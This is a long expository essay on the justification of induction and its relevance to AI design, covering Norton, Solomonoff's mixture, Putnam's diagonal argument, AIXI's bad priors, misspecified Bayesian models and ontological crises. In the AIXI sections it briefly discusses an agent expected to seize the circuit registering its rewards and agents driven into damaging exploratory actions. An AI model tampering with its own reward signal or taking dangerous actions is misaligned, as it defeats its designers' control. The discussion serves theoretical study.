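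But the guarantee only compares the method with the best candidate on the list. If the list contains only "always predict 0" and "always predict 1", whichever one the method picks is wrong half the time on the alternating signal. The guarantee also holds only if the examples are independent draws from one source, which is close to the assumption that made Carnap's rule fail. Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge both limits. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that we can justify an algorithm relative to its model, but that no model has an absolute justification.

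This lets the designer separate the procedure from the model. The procedure, which takes data and a model and returns a prediction, can go into the code with a proof of what it achieves. The model can remain an input that somebody, or perhaps the system, can replace. YKY would then be right about the procedure and Pearson about the model. But Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the two are hard to distinguish in deep learning, which trains large neural networks.

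### Norton's material theory

Norton goes further and concludes that there are no universal rules of induction. He compares two inferences. One is that some samples of the element bismuth melt at 271°C, so all samples do. The other is that some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all samples do. Both have the same form, but chemists routinely rely on inferences like the first, while the second is weak. The first is stronger because samples of a chemical element generally share their physical properties, while "wax" is a name for various mixtures.

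According to Norton, such facts license every good induction, and they hold only in particular domains. He sums this up as "All induction is local". He argues that no general rule can both cover everything and work properly. If we add to the rule that the A's must be "uniform", we can explain what that means for bismuth and wax only by mentioning facts about bismuth and wax. Bertrand Russell tried to list general postulates behind all induction, one of which ruled out action at a distance. Norton points out that induction would then be impossible in any universe where distant things act on each other directly.

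Hume assumed that all inductions rest on one principle, that nature is uniform. Sterkenburg and Grünwald describe a mistake that the philosopher Elliott Sober found in this reasoning. Every induction needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as every child has a mother but not all children have the same mother. Norton claims that Hume's problem therefore disappears, because it is the problem of justifying a universal rule of induction, and his theory has no such rule.

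### The regress objection

John Worrall and Tom Kelly both objected in 2010 that the licensing facts need support as well. For example, we know that samples of an element share their properties only because chemists generalised from samples, and that induction needed its own licensing fact. Kelly asked us to consider somebody about to make their first induction. That person knows only particular observations and what follows from them deductively, so they have no general fact to license the induction.

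Norton answers that the person can take the step provisionally. We suppose that samples of an element are alike and use this to generalise, but we must later find independent support for the supposition. If we fail, we give up whatever we inferred with its help. He argues that the claims of a mature science support one another instead of resting on ever more general principles. When the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz lectured on the conservation of energy in the 1860s, he took his evidence from falling weights, springs, heat, chemistry and electricity. Each of these areas had its own experiments, and the law later helped to support results in several of them.

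Some of the support in such a network is circular, but Norton thinks this is harmless. In *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, he compares the network to a sculpture that looks as if it should collapse, but whose six rods are held in place by cords without touching each other. Two rival networks could each support themselves, but he expects further evidence to strengthen one at the other's expense. He has also argued, more modestly, that if his theory does not stop the regress, it does no worse than all the others.

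This describes well how established sciences support their conclusions, but it explains less convincingly how to begin. Norton replies that nobody has reason to believe our ancestors were ever in the state Kelly describes, with many particular facts and no general beliefs. That may be true of people, but a programmer can put a machine in this state by switching it on with an empty memory. The machine could follow Norton's advice and adopt a provisional hypothesis. But if it had tested only bismuth, all on the same day, its first measurements would fit "samples of the same substance melt at the same temperature" and "samples measured on the same day melt at the same temperature" equally well. At that point, only the machine's design can determine which hypothesis it tries first.

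## Is there a universal rule of induction?

A designer can have a machine try every hypothesis at once instead of choosing which one it tries first. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed doing this by predicting with a weighted mixture of every hypothesis that a computer program can express. Some supporters of his method think it may solve Hume's problem. The method has a guarantee that holds for any data, but no computer can run it.

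### The mixture

Suppose that a system has to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time. A hypothesis is a program that reads the digits so far and gives a probability for the next one. One program gives each digit a probability of 1/2 forever, another is certain that the digits alternate, and another expects a 1 at every prime-numbered position. Each program is a finite text, so we can number the hypotheses 1, 2, 3 and so on, although there are infinitely many. The method then works as follows:

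1. Give each hypothesis i a positive weight w(i), so that all the weights add up to at most 1. In Solomonoff's approach, a hypothesis whose shortest program is K bits long gets a weight of about 2^−K.
2. After each digit, multiply every hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to that digit, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' theorem.
3. Predict the next digit with the average of all the hypotheses' probabilities, using the current weights.

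Write μ_i(x) for the probability that hypothesis i gives to a whole sequence x. The mixture gives x the probability

ξ(x) = w(1)μ_1(x) + w(2)μ_2(x) + w(3)μ_3(x) + …

In a mixture of only two hypotheses, suppose "the digits alternate" starts with a weight of 2^−20, about one in a million, and "the digits are tosses of a fair coin" has the rest. If the digits do alternate, each one doubles the odds in favour of the first hypothesis. The odds are about even after 20 digits and about 1,000 to 1 in favour of alternation after 30.

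### The regret bound

The guarantee is about logarithmic loss. A predictor that gave the actual digit a probability of p loses −log₂ p bits, which is zero bits when p is 1, one bit when p is 1/2, and two bits when p is 1/4. The probability it gives to a whole sequence x is the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive digits. Logarithms turn that product into a sum, so its total loss on x is −log₂ of the probability it gave to x.

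The mixture's regret against hypothesis i is its own total loss minus that of the hypothesis. On every sequence, this regret is at most −log₂ w(i). Sterkenburg gives a short proof:

- ξ(x) is a sum that includes w(i)μ_i(x), and none of its terms is negative, so ξ(x) ≥ w(i)μ_i(x).
- The regret is −log₂ ξ(x) + log₂ μ_i(x) = −log₂ (ξ(x)/μ_i(x)), which is therefore at most −log₂ w(i).

The mixture's total loss can thus exceed that of a hypothesis with a weight of 2^−20 by at most 20 bits, however long the sequence is. If that hypothesis predicts every digit correctly and with certainty, its loss is zero, so the mixture loses at most 20 bits. The mixture loses at least one bit whenever it gives the actual digit a probability of 1/2 or less, so this can happen at most 20 times.

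The no-free-lunch theorems don't contradict this, because the bound only compares the mixture with its own hypotheses. If the digits are coin tosses, no hypothesis can predict them well and neither can the mixture. Sterkenburg likens the guarantee to Reichenbach's defence of induction, since the mixture does well whenever any computable method does. This would hold even in a world that no computer could simulate.

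The mixture can learn any computable pattern because it leaves none out. The proof uses only the fact that w(i) is positive, so the result would still hold for positive weights that had nothing to do with simplicity. Sterkenburg also points out that we can define the same predictors without mentioning the length of programs. Both points count against the claim, often made by Solomonoff's supporters, that his theory justifies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses.

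### Putnam's diagonal argument

Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern. Take any program that always gives a probability for the next digit, and build a sequence against it:

1. Ask the predictor for the probability that the next digit is 0.
2. If the answer is more than 1/2, write 1. Otherwise, write 0.
3. Add this digit to the sequence and return to step 1.

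The predictor gives every digit that appears a probability of 1/2 or less, so it never learns the sequence. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program can carry out these steps by running the predictor. That program predicts every digit perfectly, while the predictor loses at least one bit per digit, so its regret relative to that program grows without limit. Solomonoff's mixture has bounded regret relative to every computable predictor, so it cannot be computable.

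The three steps, applied to Carnap's rule with λ = 2, produce 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, the alternating signal the rule could not learn. A designer can add a hypothesis that predicts this signal, but the enlarged predictor is still computable, so there is another sequence it cannot learn.

Putnam gave an example of a pattern that a good method should learn: a law that every prime-numbered position is red. Carnap replied that no physicist would seriously consider such a law, as Sterkenburg recounts in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Carnap wanted to consider only laws in which each item depends on a fixed number of items just before it. That restriction may be reasonable for physics, but users of a general reasoning system might well give it a table of prime numbers.

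Putnam thought that scientists avoid the problem because they accept the earliest proposed hypothesis that fits the data, and so will settle on the true one if anybody ever proposes it. Sterkenburg answers that this method depends on an outside supply of hypotheses. No program can list all the computable hypotheses without also listing some programs that fail to give answers, so a method that generated the whole supply would be incomputable. If we let scientists use an outside supply, a Bayesian mixture can use one too. A designer could therefore fix the rule for weighing hypotheses and let people or other programs keep adding to the list.

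### A learner that sometimes gives no answer

Putnam's construction needs a prediction at every step. Belot, in *Mechanical Turkeys*, describes a learner from a 1975 paper by Podnieks that does not always make one. After n digits, it runs roughly the first log₂ n programs on a list of all programs, side by side. When one of them reproduces every digit so far and also produces a next digit, the learner predicts that digit. A program that leads to a wrong prediction no longer fits the data, so each program can cause at most one error. The learner therefore makes at most about 20 wrong predictions in the first million digits, and on any computable sequence its error rate falls to zero.

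This is a universal rule of induction in a real sense, but if none of the programs fits, the learner waits forever, and there is no general way to tell whether a program is stuck or merely slow. When the right program is number N on the list, the learner is certain to answer only after 2^N digits, which is about 10^30 for N = 100.

Belot also considers computable Bayesian learners, which can successfully extrapolate any class of patterns that some computable learner can. But learners that do this cannot, in general, use a prior that includes everything they know or become highly confident in their predictions, however much data they see.

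### Widening the class

Solomonoff and the mathematician Leonid Levin avoided the problem in a different way, by letting the mixture include hypotheses that may stop giving answers. No program can list exactly the programs that always give an answer, but it is easy to list all programs, including those that get stuck.

A universal machine can run any program. Suppose it reads its program from a series of coin tosses, and let Q(x) be the probability that its output begins with x. A particular 10-bit program comes up about once in 1,000 tries, and a particular 30-bit program about once in a billion, so short programs contribute most to Q(x). The machine may write x and then nothing more, so the probabilities of "x followed by 0" and "x followed by 1" can add up to less than Q(x). A function with this property is called a semi-measure.

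Q is also semi-computable, meaning a program can approach its values from below. The program runs all possible inputs side by side and adds 2^−ℓ to its estimate whenever a new input of ℓ bits makes the machine print x. The estimate never falls and approaches Q(x), but nobody can tell how close it is. Q is a mixture of all the semi-computable semi-measures, and it seems to avoid Putnam's argument because it is itself one of them.

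Sterkenburg shows that the argument still applies to the predictions. To predict a 0 after x, we need the ratio Q(x0)/Q(x). Our estimates of both numbers rise as we compute, so our estimate of the ratio can go up or down. Suppose, for contradiction, that we could approach the ratio from below after all. We could then build a sequence as follows:

1. Try adding longer and longer runs of 0s to the sequence, until the predictor gives yet another 0 a probability above 1/2.
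2. Keep that run of 0s and write a 1 after it.
3. Return to step 1.

Step 1 always ends. The predictor learns every computable sequence, including one that ends in 0s forever, so its probability for another 0 must eventually exceed 1/2. An estimate that approaches the probability from below will confirm this in finite time. The constructed sequence is therefore computable, but the predictor never learns it because it expects a 0 every time a 1 appears. This contradiction shows that the ratio cannot be semi-computable.

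The ratio is only limit-computable: a program's estimates eventually settle on the right value but may move away from it before then. Putnam's original argument also rules out a best method among all limit-computable predictors, and Sterkenburg finds the same result at every higher level of the standard hierarchy of incomputable functions. In practice, somebody also has to stop the calculation to make a prediction. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, and there is a computable sequence that it cannot learn.

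### An ideal to approximate

Solomonoff knew that nobody could compute his probabilities, but he suggested in 1997 that they could serve as a "gold standard" for real systems. A programmer can limit the length and running time of the programs in the mixture, then raise both limits as computers improve. Philosophers similarly defend standards of perfect rationality by arguing that people can get closer to them even if they never meet them.

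Sterkenburg doubts that this ideal gives much guidance. Given any computable predictor, even one that always answers "1/2", we can design a universal machine and a set of limits that make it count as an approximation of the ideal. Any version we can run also loses the ability to learn every computable pattern, which was the reason for admiring the ideal. He thinks we are left with the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether we needed so much mathematics to reach it.

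That advice is more useful to a designer than he suggests, because the designer can use the regret bound to calculate the most they could lose by following it. The proof works for any list of hypotheses, including one short enough to run. A mixture of a million equally weighted programs never does more than 20 bits worse than the best of them, and doubling the list adds only one bit. The main constraint is computing time. But the bound does not help the designer choose which programs to include.

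### The choice of universal machine

A hypothesis's weight depends on the length of its shortest program, which depends on the machine that runs it. The invariance theorem limits this effect. One universal machine can run another's programs through a translator, so changing machines lengthens any hypothesis's shortest program by at most c bits, the length of the translator. The bound on regret then rises by at most about c bits. If a computable process generates the data, predictions based on either machine converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

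However, the theorem sets no limit on c. If c is 1,000, the system may make 1,000 extra mistakes before it learns a pattern. If a machine has "grue" among its basic commands, its program for "all emeralds are grue" can be shorter than its program for "all emeralds are green". A system based on that machine may therefore favour "grue" until it receives evidence from after time T.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) discusses attempts to find a natural machine. Müller (2010) considered moving at random between machines, with a move more likely when the translator between them is shorter, and tried to calculate how often each machine would be visited in the long run. The calculation has no stable answer. A designer could instead require short translators to and from some reference machine, but would then have to choose the reference machine.

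Sterkenburg reports that the philosopher Sven Neth argued in 2023 that supporters cannot say both that the choice doesn't matter in the long run because the predictions converge, and that incomputability doesn't matter because we can use approximations. Computable approximations need not converge, because each fails to learn some computable sequence that another may learn. On the alternating signal, for example, the predictions of Carnap's rule and the rule that counts transitions never converge, however much data there is. Anyone who uses an approximation must therefore defend the particular one they chose.

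### Bad priors for agents

The choice of machine matters even more for a system that acts, because such a system sees only the results of the actions it takes, while a predictor sees the next digit whatever it predicted. One such system is Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an ideal agent that considers every computable environment, weights them as Solomonoff's method does, and chooses the action with the highest expected future reward.

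Leike and Hutter use this difference to construct a "dogmatic prior". Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Choose any computable policy, however poor, and a small number ε, then proceed as follows:

1. Let ξ be an ordinary universal mixture of environments.
2. Define a "hell" environment that behaves exactly like ξ while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it.
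3. Give the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and ξ a weight of ε/2. The result is still a universal mixture, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight.

While the agent follows the policy, both parts of the mixture predict the same observations, so the probability of the hell environment stays at 1/(1 + ε) whatever the agent observes. If ε is 0.01, the agent is 99 percent sure that departing from the policy would end all reward, so it values any departure at less than 0.01. It will follow the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 reward from doing so.

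For example, suppose that the agent earns a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly, and that the policy gets only every third digit right. The agent will keep earning a third of the possible reward, although random guessing would earn half. The invariance theorem does little to prevent this. By Leike and Hutter's figures, the machine behind this prior needs only about seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. A difference that small would hardly affect a predictor, but it can keep an agent from ever trying a better policy.

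Some priors are even worse. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, from taking any action. It also describes a prior under which all actions look equally good to an agent with a limited horizon.

One remedy is to make the agent explore, for instance by Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) lists Thompson sampling as a way to reduce the problem. Leike and Hutter discuss another exploring agent whose average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whichever universal machine it uses. But this agent has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling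 into a trap where every action is equally bad, because no agent could do better from there. A designer who wants to avoid such harmful actions has to rely on assumptions about which actions are safe.

### Training networks to approximate the mixture

Researchers have also tried to train an approximation rather than program one by hand. In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues ran programs on universal machines, with limits on program length and running time, and trained neural networks to predict the output. If a network is large enough and training minimises its average logarithmic loss on such data, it predicts as the mixture of those programs would. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it adapts to a new sequence only through the digits it has read so far.

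The researchers concluded that this kind of data can help teach networks universal prediction strategies. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) reports that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, did better than every other type the researchers tried. Transformers did worse on sequences longer or shorter than those in training, which later work attributed to how the networks represented positions.

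Li and Teng (2026) worked out in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* how much of Solomonoff's guarantee still holds when training is slightly imperfect. Suppose a network's expected total loss on data drawn from the mixture is 0.01 bits above the ideal. Its extra squared error, averaged over all environments by prior weight, is then less than 0.01, but it can be enormous in a rare environment.

The proof uses an opening sequence to which the mixture assigns a very low probability. If that probability is 2^−20, a network could predict perfectly well everywhere else but guess blindly at the 10,485 digits that follow the opening. Each guess adds at most one bit of loss, and the opening occurs only about once in a million sequences, so together the guesses add less than 0.01 bits to the expected loss. But in an environment that always produces the opening, the network makes all 10,485 guesses.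 The exact mixture would make at most 20 mistakes on a perfectly predictable sequence whose hypothesis had a weight of 2^−20.

Approximation also makes the choice of universal machine more important. Li and Teng bound the average extra error of a network trained on programs for one machine and tested on environments weighted by another. If the translators between the machines need c bits, the bound includes the training error multiplied by 4^c, which is about a million when c = 10. A particular network may do much better than this upper bound, but a designer can no longer take much reassurance from the invariance theorem.

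Others have argued that ordinary language models already approximate Solomonoff's method. Wan and Mei's *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) builds a set of programs from a model's training process and proves that their combined weight is no greater than Solomonoff's prior. That is true of any subset of the programs in the prior, so the proof does not show that the combined weight is close to the prior. Wan and Mei also found that models improved more when further trained on examples they had predicted badly than on examples they had predicted well. This fits their theory, but we would expect it of almost any learner, since larger errors leave more room for improvement. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) finds no general mathematical equivalence between Transformers and Solomonoff's method, and notes that his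 guarantee of convergence does not automatically extend to them.

There is better evidence that networks favour simple patterns. Sterkenburg discusses a 2025 study by Mingard and colleagues, who filled networks with random numbers and examined the resulting functions. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often. He considers this a significant finding about one built-in assumption, but not a sign that the networks follow a universal rule. The finding does not establish which kinds of data the assumption suits.

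Li and Teng's results suggest a way to protect important tasks that are rare in the training data. If a designer reserves a tenth of the data for such a task, the bound multiplies the training error by 10 instead of a million, however rare the task was originally. The designer has to know about the task beforehand, so this does not help with problems nobody anticipated.

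## What happens when a built-in assumption is false?

If a designer fails to anticipate something, a Bayesian system can still come to believe it given enough evidence, as long as the system treats it as unlikely rather than impossible. Bayes' theorem multiplies a hypothesis's prior probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a hypothesis that starts with a probability of zero stays there whatever the system observes.

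Designers can assign a hypothesis zero probability without meaning to. Carnap's rule for red and green apples, with λ = 2, is an example. After 100 red apples, it gives a probability of 101/201, or about a half, that the next 100 will all be red, and about 1 in 10,000 that the next million will be. The probability that every apple in an endless series is red is exactly zero, and seeing more red apples never raises it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* lists "the zero prior problem" first among the open problems in universal induction.

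A designer who has thought of the law "all apples are red" in advance can easily remove this particular zero by giving half of the prior to the law and the other half to Carnap's rule. A run of 100 red apples has probability 1 under the law and 1/101 under the rule, so after such a run the odds favour the law by 101 to 1.

### Nearly certain of a falsehood

Suppose that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, but the system considers only two hypotheses, that the frequency of heads is 0.5 or that it is 0.6. It starts with even odds and sees 200 typical tosses, 140 heads and 60 tails. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The final odds are

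1.2^140 × 0.8^60 ≈ 190,000 to 1

The system is now almost certain of something false. The same tosses favour 0.7 over 0.6 by about 75 to 1, but the system never makes that comparison. More data makes it more confident in the error, and after 1,000 typical tosses the odds in favour of 0.6 exceed 10^26 to 1. Statisticians call this misspecification, meaning the truth is not among the hypotheses the system can consider.

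The false belief has some value, since 0.6 is closer than 0.5 to the true probability of 0.7. But a system whose estimate is fixed at 0.6 will accept 65 cents for a promise to pay a dollar if the coin lands heads, and it will lose an average of 5 cents per toss for as long as anyone keeps buying.

According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), the statistician Robert Berk was the first to work out where such a system ends up, in 1966. His result uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average extra logarithmic loss per observation from predicting with a hypothesis p when the true distribution is q:

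D(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ (q(x)/p(x))

For the coin, the divergence is 0.031 bits for the hypothesis 0.6 and 0.119 bits for 0.5. Each toss therefore favours 0.6 by about 0.088 bits on average. Over 200 tosses this adds up to 17.5 bits, or odds of roughly 190,000 to 1 again. Berk proved that, under certain conditions, the system's probability eventually concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence among those its prior allows.

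*The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes this as a strong guarantee of consistency, because the system finds the best hypothesis available to it even when all of them are false. But Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that this hypothesis may give badly wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about, and may not even make the best predictions. More data generally doesn't remove the effect of misspecification, although it usually reduces the influence of the prior in models with a fixed number of parameters (Jewson, 2026, *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*).

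If two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the system may never settle on one. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) considers a fair coin and a system that allows only 0.2 and 0.8 as the probability of heads. Each head adds two bits in favour of 0.8 and each tail takes two away. An ordinary result of 55 heads and 45 tails in 100 tosses puts the odds in favour of 0.8 at 2^20, or about a million to one. A later run of tails can make the system just as confident of 0.2.

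### A bad fit that lasts

Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments show that a system can also do badly for a long time when its best hypothesis is a good one. The system had to predict a number Y from up to 50 other numbers. Only the first four mattered, and Y was a tenth of their sum plus random noise. But about half of the data points were "easy" ones where Y and all the other numbers were exactly zero. Every model on the system's list wrongly assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, though the list still contained the correct formula for predicting Y.

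Standard Bayesian inference took a long time to find that formula. It favoured models with far too many predictors, and for roughly the first 100 data points its squared error was about three times that of the best model on the list. Its predicted errors were also smaller than its actual errors. It eventually recovered, but this took much more data when the researchers allowed 100 predictors instead of 50. They suspect it would never recover with infinitely many predictors, but they have not proved this for their regression problem. When they removed the easy points, which made the assumption about noise true, standard inference performed excellently and the extra predictors did no harm.

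This happens because a Bayesian system predicts with a weighted average of its models' predictions, and that average can behave unlike any single model. At an easy point, nearly all the models make similar predictions because the predictors are all zero there. Elsewhere their predictions differ, so the average spreads its probability more widely. An average of complicated models can therefore imitate noise that varies from place to place, which no single model can express. This improves the system's logarithmic loss, the measure by which Bayes' theorem weights models, but worsens its squared error.

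As a repair, Grünwald and van Ommen raise the probability that each hypothesis gave to the data to a power η, called the learning rate, before multiplying it by the prior. A rate of 1 is ordinary Bayesian inference, and a rate of 0 means that the system learns nothing. Their method, SafeBayes, chooses the rate as follows:

1. Take a list of candidate rates between 1 and 1/256.
2. For each rate, go through the data in order. Before each new point, calculate the system's probabilities from the earlier points, then record the average loss of the individual hypotheses on the new point, weighted by those probabilities.
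3. Use the rate with the smallest total loss.

Scoring the hypotheses individually, rather than as a blend, penalises a system that spreads its belief over many bad models. When half of the points were easy ones, SafeBayes needed about twice as much data as it did without them, as we would expect if easy points carry little information. Choosing the learning rate by Bayesian methods did not work. Grünwald and van Ommen concede that they deliberately chose a difficult example, and that it is not yet known how often real data behaves this way.

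A lower learning rate can't supply a missing hypothesis. In the coin example, a rate of 1/2 reduces the odds in favour of 0.6 after 200 tosses from 190,000 to about 430, but the odds still reach 190,000 after 400 tosses. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that once a system's probability has concentrated around one hypothesis, changing the rate within a fixed range makes almost no difference to its predictions, whether or not the model is correct. This is compatible with the success of SafeBayes, because the trouble in those experiments came from probability that had not yet concentrated.

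Jewson describes another repair, which replaces logarithmic loss with a different measure of error. Logarithmic loss grows without limit as the probability of an observation approaches zero, so a single mistyped number can shift the system's estimates a lot. Other measures limit this effect. But when every hypothesis is false, different measures lead the system to different answers, so the designer has to decide which errors matter.

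### Can the system notice from inside?

A system cannot detect a false built-in assumption using Bayes' theorem alone. Gelman and Shalizi point out that a Bayesian agent is certain from the start that one of its hypotheses is true. It also expects to find the true one, because it assigns zero probability to any data that would prevent this.

They recommend checking the model in a way that lies outside Bayesian updating. A posterior predictive check works like this:

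1. Pick a hypothesis at random, according to the system's current probabilities.
2. Use it to simulate a data set of the same size as the real one.
3. Repeat this many times, and see whether some summary of the real data would be unusual among the simulations.

The coin system, which now assigns almost all its probability to a 0.6 chance of heads, simulates sets of 200 tosses. Only about 2 in 1,000 sets contain 140 heads or more. The system can therefore detect that something is wrong with its hypotheses even though 0.7 is not among them.

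A check can reveal a false assumption only if someone thinks to test the right summary of the data. Suppose a system assumes exchangeability, so it treats the alternating signal 0101… as tosses of a coin with an unknown bias. If it checks the number of 1s, it finds 50 in 100 digits, which looks normal. If it checks how often the digit changes, it finds 99 changes out of 99, which a fair coin would produce about once in 10^30 attempts.

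Gelman and Shalizi describe finding and replacing a false assumption in a study of American voters. Their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs comparing the survey data with the model's predictions showed that this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect vary by state, they found a much larger gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. The researchers looked at the graphs and came up with the larger model, and a machine would need another way to do both.

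Predictive checks are also imperfect detectors. They use the same data to fit the model and to test it, which tends to make the fit look better than it is. *Exploring Learning Rate Selection in Generalised Bayesian Inference using Posterior Predictive Checks* (Zafar and Nicholls, 2024) proposes using such a check to set the learning rate, by choosing the lowest rate at which the model passes. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) proves that in a standard linear model with normally distributed noise, the result of this check is the same for every rate. Given enough data, however, checks will expose some flaw in almost any model, and the system then needs a separate standard for deciding which flaws are worth fixing.

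### Should the prior have been wider?

Many Bayesians think that a good prior makes such checks unnecessary. Gelman and Shalizi quote the statistician Mark Schervish, who wrote that "pure significance tests have no role to play in the Bayesian framework". On this view, if the prior reflects everything the system knows and covers every possibility, the posterior probabilities already contain everything that can be learned from the data. The coin example seems to support this, since a system that starts with a uniform prior over every frequency from 0 to 1 would estimate the frequency at 0.698 after the same 200 tosses, without any check.

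Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list every possibility for a serious problem. In their experience, they can always think of more models later, however many they write down. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't help much, because the system can't update that hypothesis's probability without a figure for how likely the data would be if it were true. After 140 heads in 200 tosses, for example, the system would need the probability of that result given that the truth is something nobody has thought of.

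By the early twentieth century, Newtonian physics had failed to explain the orbit of Mercury, the photoelectric effect and several other results. Physicists could tell that it needed changing before they had relativity and quantum mechanics to replace it. A system that can only compare the hypotheses on its list could not have reached that conclusion. Widening the prior is the better remedy when the designer knows what to add, and a check is useful for finding out that something is missing.

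### A world that no computer can simulate

Solomonoff's predictor has about the widest prior anyone has proposed, but even this prior gives zero probability to anything incomputable. Dai (2005), in *is induction unformalizable?*, illustrates the problem with a story. Aliens offer to sell us sealed boxes that can tell whether any given computer program will ever finish running. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in every case. Scientists test a sample box in every way they can and find no mistakes, and many people are ready to believe the aliens. But an artificial intelligence that protects Earth from fraud uses Solomonoff's prior, so it concludes that the box has been answering correctly by luck, and would conclude the same after any number of further tests.

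The designer could base the prior on a more powerful kind of computer that includes such a box. That prior would give zero probability to a box that solves the same problem for the more powerful computers, and the same failure would recur with each further step up in power. Dai also tried a prior that gives higher probability to things with shorter descriptions in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. It gives zero probability to a device that can decide whether any given statement of set theory is true.

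Dai (2009) made the argument more general in a later discussion, *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*. For any prior P, we can describe an object as "the first in alphabetical order to which P gives a probability below some extremely small number". This description is short, so a prior that favours everything with a short description should give the object a reasonable probability. By construction, P does not, so no prior can be universal in this sense.

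Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, replied that Solomonoff's method only has to predict about as well as any computable reasoner, including us if humans are computable, and doesn't have to describe the universe correctly. This is a good answer as far as prediction goes. The rule "expect any program that the box labels endless to be still running tomorrow" is computable, so the mixture can learn to follow it. If two boxes print the same incomputable sequence, the mixture can also learn to predict the second from the first. The guardian in Dai's story could come to rely on the box while denying that it is what the aliens say it is.

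Dai responded with a game in which each player has to guess the next digit instead of giving probabilities. An opponent with incomputable powers works out which digit Solomonoff's predictor will guess and writes the other one, so the predictor is always wrong. A player who always guesses 0 is right whenever the predictor guesses 1, which happens infinitely often, so the predictor falls behind without limit. Yudkowsky pointed out that the predictor's logarithmic loss would still be within a fixed amount of the other player's, because its probabilities would approach one half. Both were right, because the method's guarantee covers the probabilities it gives, and a system that has to act on those probabilities may need a different guarantee.

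*Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* leaves open whether the method might be "good enough" in practice despite its incorrect beliefs. Outside such games, those beliefs are probably a minor problem compared with the others a designer faces. But the method still assumes that the world is computable, which Sterkenburg calls hard to evaluate. He repeats a joke by Schervish, who said that, as far as he knows, nature is not bound by statisticians' limits on what they can compute.

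### A reasoner outside the world it predicts

AIXI, the ideal agent that uses Solomonoff's method to choose its actions, assumes that it is separate from its environment. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program for the environment alone. AIXI is incomputable, so none of these programs can contain an exact copy of it.

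A real robot is made of the same material as everything around it. Critics of AIXI ask what would happen if the robot considered dropping an anvil on its own computer. In every AIXI hypothesis, another observation follows each action, so none describes a world where observations stop. Even if the designer added programs that halt, AIXI would give less weight to a program that halts after the anvil falls than to one that continues, because the halting program needs an extra instruction and fits the past no better. The critics also expect AIXI to take control of the circuit that registers its rewards, since rewards are all it values, and to misjudge any change to its own thinking.

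Defenders of AIXI reply that it needs no special hypothesis about death. A program can predict that after the anvil falls, the camera will show black forever and the reward will be as low as possible, which leads the agent to avoid anvils just as well. A program can represent damage to the robot just as easily. If the robot's left and right arms swap after step 718, the program describes an environment in which actions have different effects from then on. AIXI may not know that anvils are dangerous before it has any evidence, but neither does a child. A trainer can teach AIXI, much as adults teach children, by giving it a very bad reward whenever it tries something dangerous. Defenders add that people can't understand themselves completely either.

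The reply shows that AIXI can represent more than its critics say it can, but it is less convincing about learning. An agent can't survive its own destruction to learn from it, so it has to generalise from milder damage or from what happens to other machines, and nothing in the mathematics marks those machines as similar to itself. The reply also assumes a chip with unlimited computing power, which would never need upgrading as real robots do. To judge whether a faster processor is worth installing, a robot has to predict how its own reasoning would change, and a theory that treats the reasoner as outside the world doesn't naturally accommodate that prediction.

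### When the vocabulary has to change

A system may also find that its basic concepts don't match the world. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) studies what then happens to the system's goals. A system's ontology is the set of states or objects it uses to describe its environment. Suppose somebody builds a machine to keep a room at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the machine replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may have no clearly defined atoms. The old goal then has no meaning in the new model until something translates it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

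De Blanc proposes a way to translate a goal from an old model, O₀, to a new one, O₁, when both are simple models with a finite number of states. The translation uses a map φ, which takes each state of O₁ to a set of probabilities over the states of O₀, and a second map in the opposite direction. If we translate a state into the other model, apply an action there and translate the result back, we should get nearly the same prediction as if we had applied the action in the original model. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. De Blanc measures the mismatch in both directions with Kullback–Leibler divergence, and a program searches for the maps that make the total smallest. If the old goal U gives a value to each state of O₀, the new goal gives each state of O₁ the expected value of U under φ.

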